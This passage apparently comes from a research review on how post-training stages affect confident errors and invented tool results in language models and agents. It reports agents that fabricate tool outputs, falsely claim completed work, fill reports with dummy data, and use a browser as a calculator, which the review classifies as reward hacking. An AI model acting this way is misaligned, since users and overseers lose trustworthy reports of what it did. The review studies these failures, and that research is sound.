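| Checkpoint | Confident errors | Change | Ratio to previous | Confident answers that were wrong |
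|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | | | 4% |
| SFT | 258 | +195 | 4.1 | 8% |
| DPO | 621 | +363 | 2.4 | 12% |
| RL | 852 | +231 | 1.4 | 13% |

Confident errors rose at every stage. Preference optimization added the most errors, while supervised fine-tuning multiplied them by the largest factor, so the stage that looks most responsible depends on whether stages are compared by differences or ratios. The difference is more useful for estimating how many users would see an error, and the ratio for judging how strongly a stage changed the model's existing behavior. A study of fabrication that starts from a rare behavior will face the same choice.

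Much of the increase in confident wrong answers reflects a general rise in confidence. Across the four checkpoints, the share of questions answered with high confidence rose from 6.8% to 28.5%, a factor of 4.2, and most of those answers were correct. The share of confident answers that were wrong rose by a factor of 3.3. The two factors multiply to give the overall increase of nearly 14 times.

The paper's other lineage is Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral-7B, and comparing its checkpoints raises a measurement problem similar to the format problem. The base model made 186 confident errors, the supervised checkpoint made 13, and the direct preference optimization (DPO) checkpoint made 655. If we simply compare these counts, supervised fine-tuning appears to almost eliminate confident errors, and DPO appears to increase them fiftyfold.

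Huang and colleagues attribute the dip to longer answers. The base model's answers were about three tokens long, typically just a name, while the supervised checkpoint wrote sentences of around ten tokens. Words like "the" and "official" in these sentences have moderate probabilities because the model could easily have used others, and they pull the average below the 0.95 threshold even when the name has a high probability. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.80, the supervised checkpoint made more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341), which reversed the estimated effect of supervised training. Uncertainty at the answer's first token, which does not depend on length, fell by 37% from the base model to the supervised checkpoint.

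A fabrication check could go wrong in the same way. If it looks for a sentence such as "I ran the tests", it will find more false claims in a checkpoint that writes long reports, even if an earlier checkpoint's shorter reports imply the same claims.

### Removing the chat template

Huang and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of training from that of the chat template. They tested each of three finished instruction-tuned models twice, once in its usual template and once with only the letter Q, the question and the letter A. The last column, calculated from their counts, shows how much of the increase over the base model remained without the template.

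| Model | Base | Finished, bare prompt | Finished, chat template | Increase remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 | 34% |

They conclude that changes to the weights account for "the vast majority" of the increase, but the counts do not support that wording. Removing the template eliminated between half and 85% of the added errors. Without the template, the finished models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base models, which is strong evidence that training matters.

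The comparison with the base model is also somewhat confounded, because both the weights and the prompt differ. Huang and colleagues describe the bare prompt as identical to the base model's, but the appendix shows that the base model also received two solved examples, about George Orwell and Paris, and an instruction to answer with only a name. Testing the base model on the bare prompt and the finished models on the prompt with examples would supply the missing combinations, as in the made-up table of three checkpoints and two formats.

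The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. In its main comparison, Qwen3-8B's confident errors rise from 50 to 1,768, a factor of 35.4, but in the template test they rise from 92 to 924, a factor of 10.0. Mistral-7B's errors rise from 97 to 1,366 in the main comparison and from 63 to 1,630 in the template test. For both models, the per-dataset counts in the appendix add up to the template test's totals.

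The accuracy figures also conflict. In the main comparison, instruction tuning lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 52.3% to 41.6%, but in the appendix its accuracy rises on both datasets. The number of confident errors for the base version of Llama 3.1 is given as 38, 23 and 63 in different places, so the increase to 852 by the end of Tülu 3's training could be anything from 14-fold to 37-fold. The exact ratios are therefore uncertain, but the direction is fairly secure because the finished models make more confident errors than their base models in every version of the counts, although the increase is only about 3.5-fold for Zephyr.

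### Why preference optimization might raise confidence

Huang and colleagues suggest a mechanism for the DPO stage. If m is the gap Δ<sub>preferred</sub> − Δ<sub>rejected</sub> in the DPO loss, the slope of the loss is

∂L/∂m = −βσ(−βm)

The slope shrinks as the gap widens but never reaches zero, so training can always lower the loss by widening the gap further. They argue that a model that doesn't know the right answer does this by becoming extremely confident in whichever answer it favors. The slope alone does not prove this, because the gap can also widen when the rejected response becomes less likely, without the model becoming more confident about other questions.

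They tested the idea by capping the gap. They started from a version of Mistral-7B that made 1,615 confident errors. One pass of ordinary DPO over the preference data raised the count to 1,630, and eight passes raised it to 2,409. With the cap, the count was 1,591 after one pass and 1,559 after eight. The cap clearly matters over many passes, but after one pass it made a difference of only 39 errors.

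Changing the training stage in this way gives better evidence about cause than subtracting one checkpoint's results from another's. The experiment also shows why a difference measured across a stage in one model doesn't generalize to others. DPO added 363 confident errors to Tülu 3 and 15 to this version of Mistral-7B in one pass, but the two models had different preference data and starting points.

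Guessing is the most likely link to fabrication in agents. A model that has become more confident in its guesses may be more likely to invent a result when a tool returns nothing, and less likely to express doubt when it does. But an agent can also invent a test count when it has little confidence in the exact number, because it is fully confident that some number belongs there. Only tests that give the model tools, or ask it to use tools it lacks, can show whether confidence in guesses and fabrication increase together.

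### Pipelines that leave out a stage

Comparing pipelines that include different stages shows how reinforcement learning affects models with different starting points, which subtraction can't show. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025), Yao and colleagues compared reasoning models on factual questions and concluded that those trained with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning generally hallucinated less than their starting models. Models trained with only fine-tuning on another model's reasoning, or only reinforcement learning, tended to hallucinate more.

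This result appears to conflict with the steady rise in Tülu 3, but the two studies measure different things. A model can give fewer wrong answers overall while being more confident in those that remain. The reasoning models' training pipelines also differed in data and scale as well as in stages, so the missing stage may not have caused the difference. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning has one fixed effect on honesty.

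Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two tool-using agents from the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen checkpoint, one by supervised fine-tuning and the other by reinforcement learning. They used the same simulated tasks of looking up places and doing calculations, and trained both models until performance leveled off, with similar amounts of computation. Comparing these models measures the difference between two training methods applied separately to the same starting model, whereas comparing successive checkpoints measures the effect of applying the second method after the first.

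Their tests included tools that returned an error, tools that returned nothing and tasks with no solution, which the agent should decline. Both agents did worse on these than on the familiar tasks. The reinforcement-learned agent understood the tools' descriptions better but tended not to recognize when a task was impossible, which Lv and colleagues attribute to a reward that favored only reaching an answer. That fits the reward view, although failing to decline is not the same as inventing a result, since an agent can keep trying an impossible task without stating anything false.

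### Shortcuts at three checkpoints of an office agent

Results are more encouraging for an agent trained in the usual order of stages. In *Agent-R²*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce reports, spreadsheets and presentations from real files. The supervised stage used about 3,000 runs by Claude Opus 4.5. In the reinforcement-learning stage, another model with access to evidence from the source files scored each finished document against a detailed list of criteria.

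They then examined each checkpoint's behavior on the 220 tasks of GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work. They looked for shortcuts, meaning documents that look complete although the agent has not found or checked their contents. In one case, the starting model failed to find the measurements for a materials test and wrote the report with dummy data.

| Measure | Starting model | After SFT | After RL |
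|---|---|---|---|
| Re-checks the finished document | 0.5% | 91.7% | 95.8% |
| Writes the document despite an unfixed error | 55.0% | 16.0% | 11.0% |
| Leaves placeholder text in the document | 12.5% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Numbers traceable to a source | 31.2% | 34.6% | 38.8% |
| Tool errors per task | 2.9 | 16.3 | 12.9 |
| Tasks completed | 86.8% | 78.2% | 90.9% |

All four measures of care improved at both stages, and most of the change in re-checking and in writing despite an error came from supervised fine-tuning. The expert runs presumably showed the model how to recover from errors and inspect its work, so imitating them seems to have made it more honest. Placeholder text fell to 5.7%, the same rate as in the benchmark's human-written documents. Another shortcut, code that hides an error by substituting a default value, fell from 4.1% to 0.9% during reinforcement learning.

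These results are consistent with the reward view. The grader could compare the document with the files, so an invented measurement had a fair chance of losing points, and the condition pR > h would often have failed. An agent trained with a grader that saw only a closing message might have changed in the opposite direction. Pan and colleagues also trained a version without the criteria in its reward, but they compared only the overall scores (49.5% without the criteria, 51.0% with them), not the shortcuts. We therefore don't know how much the criteria themselves contributed to honesty.

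Two features of the comparison limit what it can show about training stages. The model the paper calls the base, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, is a reasoning model that had already been through post-training, so the first column doesn't show what pretraining alone produces. The checkpoints also faced very different situations. After supervised fine-tuning, the agent took 39.0 tool steps per task instead of 6.7 and ran into more than five times as many errors. The rate of writing despite an error is a share of error episodes, so when there are many more episodes, a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer bad documents.

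A handoff would address that problem. The researcher could give all three checkpoints the same files and history, ending at the same unfixed spreadsheet error, and see which of them repair the error, report it or make up a number.

### Open models with released stages

Several developers release weights from more than one training stage, so outside researchers can run these tests without training anything. Tülu 3 offers a base model and checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning. Zephyr offers the same stages except reinforcement learning. OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, also has checkpoints from successive stages. For agents, Agent-STAR provides supervised and reinforcement-learned versions at three sizes, which Liu and Qian used for TravelPlanner. SkillRL provides the supervised and reinforcement-learned pair they used for ALFWorld.

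Neither Huang and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues measured invented tool results. The Tülu 3 checkpoints suit no-tool probes well because all four could receive the same requests in both plain text and the chat template. Around a thousand prompts per checkpoint would be enough to detect a difference of about three points. The checkpoints suit fault injection less well because the base model would need transcripts written for it.

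However, isolated probes could miss part of the effect. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) found that models could identify an impossibly narrow confidence interval when reviewing a claim by itself, but gave the same claim nearly as much weight as a valid one when combining four conflicting sources. They report that the post-training pipelines they examined strengthened this reliance on apparent rigor. Agents may overlook empty tool results in the same way, so a stage comparison needs long tasks as well as no-tool probes.

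A researcher could test the Agent-STAR checkpoints on TravelPlanner, a long task whose facts can be checked because its flights, hotels and restaurants come from a fixed database. The researcher could compare each submitted itinerary with the tool results from the same run and count the flights that no search had returned. If the supervised and reinforcement-learned checkpoints were handed the same search history and each wrote an itinerary from it, any difference in invented flights would come from the checkpoint writing the plan.

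## Comparing tool-trained, chat-only and reasoning-trained variants

Training with tools is an obvious possible cause when an agent invents tool results. A model rewarded for calling tools might keep calling them when none are available. Another possible cause is reasoning training, which teaches a model to write a long chain of thought before it acts. Transluce raised this possibility early, when it compared OpenAI's o-series and GPT models.

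Developers often teach reasoning and tool use in the same stage, so comparing checkpoints from one pipeline rarely separates their effects on fabrication. Researchers can instead train variants, which are models that start from the same checkpoint and differ in one part of their training.

### A matched pair

To measure the effect of tools, a researcher would train two copies of one checkpoint with the same questions, reward and number of updates. One copy can call tools during training, while the other, the chat-only copy, has to answer directly. Both copies should be able to answer the questions, which could be calculations that a model can do with or without Python, because otherwise the chat-only copy would get no reward and learn nothing.

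The researcher then tests both copies with tools on, using fault injection, and with tools off, using no-tool probes. The rates below are made up.

| Model | Tools on: fabricates after a failed call | Tools off: invents a result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 20% | 10% |
| Chat-only copy | 22% | 14% |
| Tool-trained copy | 9% | 25% |

In this example, tool training makes the agent more honest about failed calls and less honest when it has no tools. Real models might well show the same pattern. In Gurram's evaluation of 13 models, those that skipped the tool call more often also tended to fabricate more (a rank correlation of 0.88). Training that teaches a model to make the call could therefore reduce fabrication when tools are available, even if the model then too often tries to call tools it doesn't have.

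The chat-only copy is a control, because any further training can change a model's honesty. With tools off, the tool-trained copy's fabrication rate is 15 points higher than the starting checkpoint's. Chat-only training also raised the rate by 4 points, so tool training accounts for the other 11.

It is hard to give both copies the same amount of training. Two GRPO runs with equal numbers of updates can change a model by very different amounts, because the model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all earn the same reward, since their advantages are all zero. A study should also report how much reward each run gained.

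### Missing tools and distractors

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this design. Its benchmark, SimpleToolHalluBench, covers 296 tools and has two tests. In the missing-tool test, the user asks for a tool by name, as in "Please use the get_restaurant_address tool", but the model has no tools. In the distractor test, the user describes a task that the model's only tool cannot do. For example, the user wants to reroute a vehicle around road works, but the tool recalibrates the vehicle's sensors.

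ChatGPT-4o wrote the requests, and human annotators removed any that a model could partly answer from memory. DeepSeek-R1 judged the responses, counting one as a hallucination if the tested model said the missing tool existed, called it, tried to create it or answered the question directly.

These rules cover more than fabrication. When asked for a restaurant's address, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote that it had used the tool and found "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA", which is a fabricated result. When asked to transfer $500, a version trained with tools printed a call to a nonexistent function and said the call "will transfer" the money. The judge counted both responses, although the second invents a tool without claiming a result.

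The distractor test measures fabrication less directly, because a model can fail it by calling a real but unsuitable tool without saying anything false. Its prompt also tells the model that it needs to call functions to get information or perform actions, so a model that follows instructions may call the sensor tool for that reason.

### Reinforcement learning with and without tools

Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on SynTool, a set of synthetic tasks that each come with the tools needed to solve them. They used an existing method, ReCall, in which the model reasons, calls tools, reads the results and gets a reward based on the outcome. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and ran SimpleToolHalluBench on each. Both hallucination rates rose as the model got better at the tasks. By the end of training, the missing-tool rate had risen from 34.8% to 90.2% and the distractor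 rate from 54.7% to 100%.

General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. Its scores on two tests of instruction following fell by only 2.6 and 1.4 points, and its score on a separate benchmark of multi-turn tool calls rose from 13.6 to 23.5. (The starting score of 13.6 also shows that the original model already had some skill with tools, so it was not a true chat-only model.)

Training the same starting model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems with no tools, also raised both hallucination rates. This is the best evidence in the paper that a model doesn't need tool training to become more likely to invent tools. But it doesn't show that reasoning is responsible. Every GSM8K problem has an answer and every SynTool task has a solution, so neither run rewarded the model for saying that it couldn't do something. A useful control would mix in unsolvable problems and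 reward the model for recognizing them.

To separate the effect of reasoning from that of tool training, Yin and colleagues ran two versions of the SynTool training with the same data, reward and settings. The model had to write its reasoning before each tool call in one version and called tools directly in the other. They also tried two remedies on the model that reasoned: an instruction not to use tools it didn't have, and DPO training that preferred honest refusals to invented calls. The table lists all five results by reward on SynTool.

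| Model | Missing tool | Distractor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Direct tool training | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Reasoning before acting, then DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |
| Reasoning before acting, with instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Reasoning before acting | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is most closely associated with the reasoning step, not with reinforcement learning in general.

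### Did reasoning cause the jump?

The two training runs also differed in how much the model learned. Reward rose by 0.06 with direct tool training and by 0.23 with reasoning, nearly four times as much. If hallucination rose in proportion to reward, direct training would have added about 14 points to the missing-tool rate. It added 6.6 points, with an approximate 95% interval from −1.2 to 14.4. The data are therefore compatible with direct tool training having no effect and, barely, with a proportional increase.

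Both hallucination rates in the table rise whenever reward rises, including from one remedy to another. This fits the reliability-capability trade-off that Yin and colleagues describe. But it also means reasoning may have mattered mainly because it let the model learn more from tasks that never reward a refusal.

A researcher could use the saved checkpoints to check this by comparing the finished direct run with the reasoning run at the point where its reward had just reached 0.28. A missing-tool rate near 41% at that checkpoint would suggest that the amount of learning explains the gap, and a rate near 90% would suggest that reasoning does. But if reasoning raises hallucination by making tool use more rewarding, matching the runs on reward would hide part of its effect. A study should therefore compare the runs both at equal reward and at equal numbers of updates, and repeat each run with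 different random seeds.

Yin and colleagues also compared the model's internal activations before and after mathematics training, using centered kernel alignment, a similarity measure that runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Similarity stayed above 0.9 on mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 on tool requests. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) repeats this finding and presents the "representation collapse" as the mechanism behind the hallucinations.

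In an additional analysis of the model trained on SynTool, which had the 90.2% hallucination rate, representational similarity in the early layers fell to about 0.86 to 0.88 on both tool tasks and mathematics. Its tool representations therefore didn't collapse more than its mathematics representations. This analysis and the earlier one used different inputs, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but the size of the shift doesn't obviously track hallucination. Yin and colleagues say they don't have a complete causal account.

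### Released pairs and their starting points

Yin and colleagues also ran the benchmark on eight pairs of released models or settings. The table shows the missing-tool rates, converted to cases out of 296.

| Pair | Without reasoning | With reasoning | How the two are related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 103 | 220 | Different starting models |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 185 | 285 | Separate training from a base model |
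| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | 52 | Separate training from a base model |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct, Thinking | 10 | 87 | Separately released variants |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct, Thinking | 11 | 18 | Separately released variants |
| Kimi-K2 Instruct, Thinking | 3 | 13 | Separately released variants |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 12 | 16 | Same weights |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 15 | 26 | Same weights |

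The count rises in every row, and the distractor test results all go in the same direction. Chance would rarely produce such a consistent pattern. It is less clear what the individual gaps measure.

The two R1-Distill models are smaller models that learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Qwen version started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and the Llama version from the Llama-3.1-8B base model. Neither started from the instruct model in its row. The instruct models were trained as assistants, which may have taught them to decline some requests, so the large gaps could partly reflect training that the distilled models never had. R1 itself has a similar problem, since DeepSeek's model card says it was trained from the base version of V3, not the chat model.

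*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports more hallucination on factual benchmarks after reasoning training, but it relies on many of the same mismatched pairs. Yao and colleagues tried to compare each model with its real starting point. R1-Distill-Llama-8B still averaged only 25.6% accuracy on two sets of factual questions, compared with 35.2% for the Llama base model it started from, so distillation did harm factual recall in this case. Finding out whether it also made the model invent tools would require testing the base model, with the format problems that involves.

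Factual accuracy is a poor substitute for that test. Yao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than the V3 chat model on both sets of questions but invented missing tools more often on SimpleToolHalluBench. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports continuing debate over whether reasoning models hallucinate more after a complete training pipeline.

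The Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B rows avoid the problem of different starting points, because a user can switch thinking mode on or off in the same model. They also show some of the smallest effects. For Qwen3-8B, the difference between 4.1% and 5.4% is four cases, with an interval from −2.1 to 4.8 points. For Qwen3-32B, the interval is −0.4 to 7.8 points. Only one of the four comparisons is clear: on the distractor test, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's rate from 36.2% to 56.8%. Even that increase may not come from thinking alone, because the benchmark has different prompts for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and the reasoning prompt tells the model to think and then call a function.

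Reasoning is also not the main thing that determines how often these models invent tools. Qwen3-8B with thinking on invented them in 5.4% of cases, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had no reasoning training, did so in 34.8%. Something else in the newer model's training must have mattered much more.

### Removing reasoning at test time

By contrast, Kaynar and colleagues found that fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs when they repeated their broken-tool experiment, RetryRealistic, with agents that acted without first writing out their reasoning.

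The agents gave the correct answer in 45.6% of runs with reasoning and 45.5% without. Honest failures fell from 37.1% of runs without reasoning to 28.9% with it, so nearly all the added fabrication came from runs that would otherwise have ended in an admission of failure. Fabrication rose from 32% to 47% of failed runs.

The increase was largest where an agent could have spotted the problem by looking at the data. Fabrication rose from 38% to 52% on partial data and from 16% to 28% on malformed output. Kaynar and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives the agent a chance to remark that a result looks incomplete before using it. But fabrication rose for every type of fault and every model, so noticing bad data can't be the whole explanation. An error such as "permission denied" is already explicit, and writing out its reasoning may also make an agent more likely to report it.

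In *Screenshots or Tools?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) also found fewer false reports from a reasoning model, this time with working tools. They gave the Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-VL-8B the same 309 desktop tasks in the same harness, where the models could click through a graphical interface or call text-based tools. The Thinking model wrongly declared success on 21.7% of tasks and the Instruct model on 33.0%. The gap is partly because the Instruct model failed more tasks. Among failed tasks, the rates were about 33% and 41%.

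The Instruct model also used invented tool names 97 times, though only in two tasks, while the Thinking model never did. Fan and colleagues treat their results as an association because the two versions differ in more than their reasoning. They also report false successes only for runs with the text tools available. Without the same count for the graphical interface alone, we can't tell how many of the Instruct model's false claims were due to the tools.

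### How both findings can hold

The experiments changed different things and put the agents in different situations.

| Comparison | Where reasoning differed | Situation | Rate without reasoning | Rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynTool training | Training and test | No tool | 41.4% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3-8B thinking mode | Test only | No tool | 4.1% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B thinking mode | Test only | No tool | 5.1% | 8.8% |
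| RetryRealistic | Test only | Faulty tool | 25.6% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B versions | Training and test | Working tools | 33.0% | 21.7% |

Reasoning could reduce fabrication after a faulty result but increase invented calls when a tool is missing, even in the same model. When an agent receives half a table, reasoning gives it time to examine what came back. In the missing-tool test, the model has no result to examine and can only plan what to do next. If its training rewarded plans that relied on tool calls, more planning may lead to more calls.

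The definitions also differ. A model that invents a tool, gets an error back and then admits the problem would count as hallucinating in SimpleToolHalluBench but not as fabricating in RetryRealistic.

None of these comparisons varied reasoning in training alone. A researcher could do so by testing both SynTool models with and without written reasoning, suppressing it in the model trained to reason and prompting the other to reason before it acts. Both would face missing tools and faulty results. If the model trained to reason still invented tools when it wasn't reasoning, the cause would be what it had learned in training. Its response to the $500 request hints at this, since it printed the call to a nonexistent tool without any reasoning, but that is a single example.

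### Testing with tools on and off at two stages

*PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how to run the tools-on and tools-off test on both supervised and reinforcement-learned checkpoints. It measures accuracy rather than fabrication, but most of the design could be reused to study fabrication.

All three models started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images, and had one tool that enlarges part of an image and another that runs Python code. Each model had supervised fine-tuning on its own dataset of 2,000 example runs, and the three datasets had approximately the same total length. Each dataset included the same 500 runs without tools. The other 1,500 runs had one tool call each in the Low dataset, two or three in Medium, and at least four in High. All three models then had the same reinforcement learning on the same 16,384 questions, with a reward only for a correct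 final answer.

Every checkpoint answered 6,431 test questions twice, once with up to eight tool calls allowed and once with no tools.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy, tools on | Accuracy, tools off | Difference | Runs with a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, SFT | 59.34% | 59.65% | −0.31 | 67.72% |
| Low, RL | 67.67% | 67.66% | +0.02 | 75.04% |
| Medium, SFT | 47.43% | 62.14% | −14.71 | 58.50% |
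| Medium, RL | 67.66% | 70.56% | −2.90 | 20.82% |
| High, SFT | 43.45% | 63.52% | −20.07 | 50.60% |
| High, RL | 66.24% | 68.90% | −2.66 | 5.38% |

The three final models have almost the same results with tools on, but the other columns show that they reached them differently. After supervised fine-tuning, access to tools lowered the High model's accuracy by 20 points. Reinforcement learning reversed most of that loss, while the model nearly stopped calling tools.

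Hu and colleagues explain this with an idealized model of reinforcement learning, in which the probability of each rollout grows in proportion to its reward minus the average reward A. Let I be the share of rollouts with a tool call, C the accuracy of those rollouts and D the accuracy of the rest. Since A = IC + (1 − I)D,

dI/dt = I(C − A) = I(1 − I)(C − D)

Tool use spreads when rollouts with tools succeed more often than rollouts without them, and otherwise dies out. The same derivation works for any division of rollouts into two groups, so fabrication spreads if rollouts with a fabricated result receive more reward on average than those without one. This condition resembles pR > h, except that it compares fabricating rollouts with all others, not only with honest reports of failure.

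Accuracy with tools off gives a rough idea of where a model could skip a tool call, make up a plausible result and still earn the full reward. The three final models answered between 68% and 71% of the questions correctly without tools. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) likewise finds that multimodal agents make most of their tool calls on samples that a reference without tools already answers correctly. If the reward view is right, fabrication during training should grow fastest on questions that the model can answer without its tools.

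Hu and colleagues also tested whether the amount of reasoning in the training examples matters. From the High dataset they kept the runs with the most reasoning before each call, about a quarter of the training text, and repeated them to keep the total amount of training about the same. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on these runs had an accuracy of 69.75% with tools on, compared with 66.24% for the original model, but it was no better with tools off (68.57% against 68.90%).

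It also made better use of what its tools returned. As graded by a language model on a sample of runs, it correctly interpreted and applied 71.3% of successful code outputs on one mathematics benchmark, up from 41.9%, and 84.2% on another, up from 58.5%. A random selection with a similar mix of examples reached 68.39% accuracy, so the reasoning accounts for only part of the improvement. Still, learning to reason before a tool call evidently doesn't have to make a model worse at using the result.

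A fabrication study could keep this setup and add a chat-only model, fine-tuned on 2,000 runs without tools. The researcher would turn tools off and count the answers in which each model claims to have enlarged an image or run code. If the Low, Medium and High models made more of these claims than the chat-only model, that would suggest that tool training contributes to fabrication. Comparing models trained on the filtered dataset and on the matched random selection could test the role of reasoning, since the two datasets differ mainly in how much reasoning comes before each tool call.

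## Changing one part of the training environment at a time

To prevent fabrication, a developer needs to know which part of the training environment to fix. The tasks may all have solutions, so the agent never practices admitting failure. The tools may return unrealistic results, or the grader may miss false reports. The most direct test is to change one of these, train again from the same checkpoint and compare the two models. Few published experiments do this, and most of them measure a related behavior rather than fabrication itself.

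### A browser used as a calculator

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) calls this "calculator hacking" and classifies it as reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing what the developers intended. The log contains a real browser call, so checking only whether the tool ran would miss the deception.

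OpenAI reportedly traced the behavior to a training error that rewarded superficial tool use. This is plausible because, if a grader gave credit for any browser call, using the browser to add two numbers would earn as much as a real search and leave the model with less to read. The timing also fits, since the behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1.

The published evidence for this cause is thin. Neither Williams and colleagues nor OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the faulty reward, compares checkpoints from before and after it took effect, or reports a training run with the error corrected. The system card's name for the behavior, "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", suggests that the incentive may instead have been to escape a requirement to cite sources.

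Later models still did it. Williams and colleagues measured rates in ChatGPT traffic and also tried to forecast them. For the forecast, they cut off real GPT-5.2 conversations after a user's message and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. The table shows cases per 100,000 replies, as labeled by another OpenAI model.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
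| Uses the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Misstates or invents tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Falsely claims to have completed the work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |

If one error in GPT-5.1's training caused the calculator habit and OpenAI then corrected it, the threefold rise from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 needs another explanation. GPT-5.4 may have picked up the habit from shared training data, or its own training environment may have had a similar flaw. OpenAI also adjusts system prompts after a release, so training may not explain the whole change.

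The forecast for calculator use was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between their test environment and production. The same model therefore showed the habit far less often in the test environment than in production, which supports the deployment view even in the case that looks most like a training error.

The rise in misstated and invented tool results is closer to fabrication, and the forecast for it was accurate. The forecast used conversations with the older model, so a change in what users asked for is unlikely to explain the increase. The model's training is the more likely cause, but this doesn't show which part of it was responsible.

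### Practicing with broken tools

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a change to the training environment. Earlier reasoning models had made up information when a browsing tool was unreliable, so OpenAI disabled tools during training, or made them return error codes, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete the task. OpenAI also rewarded this admission in coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, such as missing network access, and in requests that lacked something essential, such as the image a question was about.

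The next table compares the resulting model, gpt-5-thinking, with its predecessor, o3. The rates are the shares of responses classified as deceptive.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% | 90% |

These improvements are large, but the two models differ in much more than their practice with broken tools. For example, OpenAI also worked on reducing factual errors in GPT-5. On prompts representative of ChatGPT use, the share of factual claims containing an error was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, about the same relative fall as in coding deception. Some of the gain in honesty could have come from that work or from greater general ability.

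An ablation would train two copies of gpt-5-thinking from the same checkpoint and give only one of them the broken-tool tasks. OpenAI introduced the faults and the reward for admitting failure together, so separating their effects would require a third copy that trains with broken tools but earns nothing for an admission. That copy might fabricate more than one that had never seen a fault, because a false report would be its only way to earn a reward on those tasks.

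The model improved less on AbstentionBench, a public benchmark that includes questions with no proper answer. It recognized 53% of the cases where it should decline, compared with 44% for o3. The larger gains came on tests that closely resemble the training tasks. This suggests that the training helped, but the model may have learned to recognize particular kinds of failure more than to report failure in general.

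### Adding problems that have no answer

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) made the kind of controlled comparison missing for GPT-5, though with mathematics problems and no tools. They trained open models on about 40,000 competition problems and varied the share replaced with unsolvable versions from 0% to 50%. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unsolvable versions, for instance by deleting a fact needed for the solution. Every training question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

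The reward was 1 for a correct answer to a solvable problem or for "I don't know" on an unsolvable one, and 0 otherwise. The table compares ordinary training with training in which 10% of the problems were unsolvable. The middle columns show how often each model declined to answer problems from a separate set that humans had labeled unsolvable. The last two show its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of solvable problems.

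| Starting model | Declined, ordinary | Declined, 10% unsolvable | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, 10% unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 70% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 72% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 43% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 70% | 70% |

The reward rule explains why so few unsolvable problems can have such a large effect. Suppose the model thinks a problem is unsolvable with probability v, and would solve it with probability q if it is solvable. Declining has an expected reward of v, and answering has an expected reward of (1 − v)q, so declining is better when

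v > (1 − v)q

In ordinary training every problem has an answer, so v is 0 and declining never earns reward. Once some problems are unsolvable, a model that solves 70% of the solvable ones should decline any problem it thinks is more than 41% likely to be unsolvable. It gets more reward if it learns to notice when a fact is missing.

The proportion of unsolvable problems also matters because a model that cannot tell them from solvable ones has to use that proportion as its estimate of v. When 10% of the problems are unsolvable, such a model should decline everything only if it solves fewer than 11% of the solvable ones. When 50% are unsolvable, declining everything is always at least as good as answering. High refusal rates after training on the 50% mixture would therefore be weak evidence that a model had learned to recognize unsolvable problems. After training on the 10% mixture, the models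 still solved most of the problems they had solved before, so they must have learned to tell many unsolvable problems from solvable ones.

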